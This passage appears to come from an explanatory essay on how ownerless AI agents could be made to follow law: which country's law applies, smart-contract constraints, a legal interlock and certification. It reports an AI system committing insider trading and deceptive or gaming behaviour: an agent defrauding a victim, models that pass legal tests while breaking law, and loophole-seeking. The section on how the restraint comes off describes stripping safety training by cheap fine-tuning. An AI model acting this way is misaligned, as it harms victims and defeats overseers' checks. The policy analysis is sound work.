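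An AI developer could instead train an agent to follow moral principles. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give four reasons to prefer law. Democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than a list of values, come from a few recognized sources, and are usually more precise, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. All four reasons are weaker for an agent that works across borders. Portuguese voters have no say in Singapore's statutes, and two countries' courts can settle the same question differently.

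The 2025 article leaves open which laws an agent should follow. It mainly considers which areas of law to include, and would start with central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, because it matters more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. It is obvious which country's law applies to an agent that works for the American government, but not to one without an operator. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* covers only compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", which doesn't settle which country's law applies either.

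The article suggests that when the law is unclear, an agent could predict how a court would rule. It shouldn't be allowed to count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. An agent without an operator would need a further instruction, because it could correctly predict that no court will ever get hold of it. It would have to predict how a court would rule if somebody did bring the case, and its maker would have to specify which country's court.

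### Three candidate rules

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists links that could determine which country's law an AI system follows: where it operates, and the locations of its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people it affects. An agent without an operator has no known deployer or user and can switch servers at will, and the developer of the weights may have no other connection with what it does. That leaves the location of the people it affects. The agent's maker could also specify a governing law in the code, or choose a core of prohibitions that most legal systems share.

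**A law named in the code.** A maker could instruct the agent to follow the law of one country, such as Singapore. The agent would need access to that law but wouldn't need to know where anybody is, so the people it deals with couldn't change which law it follows by lying about their location. The maker could abuse this arrangement by naming a country with weak laws, and a small state could attract makers by offering such laws, as some states do with ship registration. Many statutes also apply only to conduct with some connection to the state that passed them, so an agent that reads its instruction literally might conclude that Singapore law doesn't forbid cheating someone in Lisbon. The maker should therefore instruct the agent to act as if it were a person in Singapore dealing with another person there.

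The agent could be built to follow **the law of the place its actions affect**. This rule gives people the protection of the law they live under, and it resembles the rule European courts use for most torts. But the agent has to find out where people are, and a wallet address doesn't show that. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data, information about the user, and up-to-date legal databases. A customer could still disguise her location to get a service her own country forbids, and an agent trained to make money might learn not to ask where its customers are. If one message reaches people in 30 countries, the agent has to comply with the law of all 30 or leave some people out.

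The agent would also have to distinguish jurisdiction from governing law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats this distinction as basic for any AI that reasons about law.

**A common core.** The maker could forbid the agent to kill, steal, threaten, break into computers or lie to people for money. The agent would then need to know very little law, but it would still need to know the facts, because somebody could manipulate it by convincing it that a fake investment is real. The maker could also base the rules on international texts. Kolt and colleagues mention universal human rights as a possible standard where a country's own law is unjust, and *Treaty-Following AI* examines agents that follow the text of a treaty. But human rights treaties mostly set obligations for states, so somebody would have to turn them into rules for a trading agent.

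Even a short list of legal prohibitions could make a great deal of difference for an agent whose maker trained it only to trade profitably. A reader of O'Keefe's post objected that the laws worth following might be too few to matter, since an AI that follows human preferences would obey the obviously good ones anyway. That is a fair point about an agent whose training has gone well.

All three rules would probably have stopped the 200,000-dollar fraud in the Lisbon case, because such fraud is illegal in almost every country. The rules differ more when the agent does something less obviously wrong.

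| What the agent might do | Singapore law named in the code | Law of the place affected | Common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the woman a fake investment | Refuses, if the wording covers people abroad | Refuses under Portuguese law | Refuses |
| Sell her a genuine investment without a licence | Applies Singapore's licensing rules and ignores Portugal's | Refuses if Portugal requires a licence | Probably goes ahead |
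| Keep ether bought with two victims' money | Applies Singapore's rules on what victims can reclaim | Gets possibly conflicting answers from Portugal and Brazil | Knows that keeping it is wrong, but not how to divide it |

A careful maker could combine the three rules. The agent would always follow the common core, add the law of the place affected when it has good evidence of where people are, and use the named law for questions the other two do not answer.

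### A clause that guides the agent but doesn't bind the victim

An instruction in an agent's code to follow Singapore law affects only what the agent does, even though it resembles a governing law clause in a contract. Two companies that choose Singapore law in such a clause agree that a judge should use it to settle their disputes. The woman in Lisbon never agreed to the maker's instruction and has probably never seen it.

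European rules would protect her even if the agent had put the clause in its investment offer. Under Rome II, people can agree on the law for a tort after the harm has happened, but only businesses can do so in advance, in a freely negotiated agreement. Under the parallel regulation on contracts, a consumer generally keeps the protection of her home country's law if a business has directed its activities there. The clause also differs from a law named in a token, which binds people under UNIDROIT's Principles because they acquired the token, since receiving a message from an agent isn't comparable to acquiring property.

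A judge could still treat the clause as evidence. If the releaser is ever found and sued for carelessness, a serious attempt to make the agent obey the law would help their defence. A clause that names a country with no effective fraud law would weaken it.

### When nobody is left to receive an order

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that almost all regulation depends on "normative address", which means telling a rule to somebody who can understand it and act on it. This includes rules that apply before any harm is done, such as licensing. Normative address works only if regulators can identify that person, have authority over them and can tell whether they comply, and if that person can change the system.

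This can fail in two ways when AI is decentralized. In an "accountability gap", regulators can't find anybody to address. In an "incapacitation gap", they find somebody who can't stop the software, as with the developers of Tornado Cash. The Lisbon agent has both gaps.

Hu and Rong would therefore put constraints into the technology that agents depend on. They compare this to the barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not a driver knows the traffic laws. One of their examples is ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for paying agents. A smart contract holds the customer's money until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. An agent that hasn't done the job doesn't get paid, so nobody has to punish it afterwards.

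Hu and Rong want constraints that work even if the agent understands nothing, whereas the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose relies on the agent's ability to read and apply a rule. Nobody can talk a smart contract out of its conditions the way people talked Freysa out of its instructions. But a smart contract can't tell an honest investment from a fake one unless a person or another AI system judges it, so preventing fraud still takes some of the judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues want to build into the agent. The standard also protects only people who use it, and a fraudulent agent would ask its victim to pay directly or suggest an evaluator that it controlled.

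Hu and Rong accept that constraints of this kind give great power to whoever designs them. They set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy.** Somebody with proper authority must have approved the constraints. A building code authorizes a fire exit, but no comparable law may stand behind a blockchain's rules.
- **Contestability.** People must be able to challenge and revise them, for instance through upgrades or expiry dates.
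- **Transparency.** The designers must explain the values and trade-offs in language that people can read, as well as publishing the code.
- **Non-domination.** No group, including designers and rich token holders, may use its control over the system arbitrarily.

A law clause could easily meet the transparency condition, but contestability is much harder for an agent without an operator. Correcting a mistake in the clause requires somebody who can change it, but that person has a good deal of control over the agent and starts to look like its operator. An expiry date is the best solution, because a maker can set one before release and then leave. The agent would stop trading after, say, two years, and anybody who wanted it to continue would have to release a new version and take responsibility for it.

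### Checking each act against current law

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, deals with changing law in more detail. Every act of a registered agent has to go through a checkpoint called a legal interlock, which an organization can install where the agent can't interfere with it. The interlock compares the act with the agent's legal terms. It then allows the act, denies it, refers it to the responsible person, or forwards it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks.

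A "legal context clause" in those terms incorporates the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at the time of each act, so the agent's maker doesn't have to predict how the law will change. Ordinary software can check simple terms, such as a spending limit. A separate evaluator judges vaguer ones, such as whether a message would mislead a customer. The system can also learn from the responsible person's past decisions, but what it learns can only make the checks stricter.

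The interlock works from a stored copy of the terms when it loses contact with the central system. That copy is valid for a limited time, after which the agent's authority shrinks or ends. This time limit is probably the most useful feature for an agent whose owner dies or disappears. If the owner has to renew the agent's credentials regularly, the agent will lose its authority soon after the owner is gone, without anyone having to find the agent.

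These measures restrain an unregistered agent only if the businesses it deals with refuse to serve it. The woman in Lisbon sent her tokens from one wallet to another, so no business could have refused. The proposal is also untested, and it lists testing among its open questions. Most of its authors work for a company that has applied for patents on the design.

### How easily the restraint comes off

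Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, which can remove what the developer built in. In 2023 a Princeton-led team undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that none of the standard safety tools for closed models give reliable assurance once the weights are public.

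Leaving material out of a model's training data can create a longer-lasting restriction. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with material about biological threats. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, apparently because it had never learned the basics. This method is unlikely to work against fraud, because writing a dishonest investment offer requires mostly the same knowledge as writing an honest one.

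Secure enclaves can help a well-meaning maker preserve the agent's built-in obedience to law, because the hardware that stops a court from changing the agent also stops a criminal from retraining it. However, attestation can't prove that the code makes the agent behave lawfully, and the protection ends if the agent can replace its own model or start copies with different instructions.

An agent built to obey the law can fail to do so even if no one tampers with it. Kolt and colleagues point to an experiment in which an AI system engaged in insider trading, and warn that training models to pass legal tests may produce models that break the law in ways the tests don't detect. An agent could also follow the letter of the law while exploiting loopholes that legislators haven't noticed.

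### Why an anonymous maker would bother

Someone who releases an agent to commit fraud has no reason to make it obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several measures that don't depend on the maker's goodwill. Courts could let people cancel contracts that they were talked into by an agent not designed to obey the law. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks proof that it follows the law. Chip makers could design processors that run only certified agents.

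The chip proposal is the most relevant to the Lisbon case, because the agent needs enclaves and only a few companies make processors with them. But the agent could move to ordinary machines if it accepted the risk that their owners would read its key. A certifier would also have to decide which country's law applies, and governments might not accept each other's certificates.

A simpler option is for model developers to train open-weight models to refuse fraud. Every agent built on such a model then starts out with that restraint, and a releaser who doesn't want it has to remove it. This won't stop a determined fraudster, but it could restrain agents released by hobbyists, agents whose owners later lose their keys, and copies that nobody meant to create. Built-in obedience is much more promising for these agents than for agents designed to steal.

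### Keeping up with the law, and choosing it for other people

An agent that looks up the current law avoids obeying repealed statutes, but it has to trust its source. A fraudster could set up a convincing legal database that contains a false exemption. An official database with digital signatures would be safer, but the government that runs it could change the agent's conduct by changing an entry.

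Governments already change people's conduct by changing the law, but people can break a law they think is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that software that never breaks the law would fully enforce rules that legislators never expected to be fully enforced. Kolt and colleagues say that an AI system clearly shouldn't obey a law that supports genocide or slavery, but they see danger in letting it choose which laws to follow. Unjust laws are a particular problem for the rule that applies the law of the place affected, because an agent that obeys every local law would also obey local censorship laws. Giving the common core priority would deal with a law that orders serious violence, but not with most unjust laws.

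The maker of an ordinary product also makes choices for strangers, but a court can order a recall. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following agent in the United States behaves. They suggest giving such cases to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. If a popular open-weight model were built to follow one country's law, that country's judges could change how agents built on it behave everywhere, including agents dealing with people who can't vote there.
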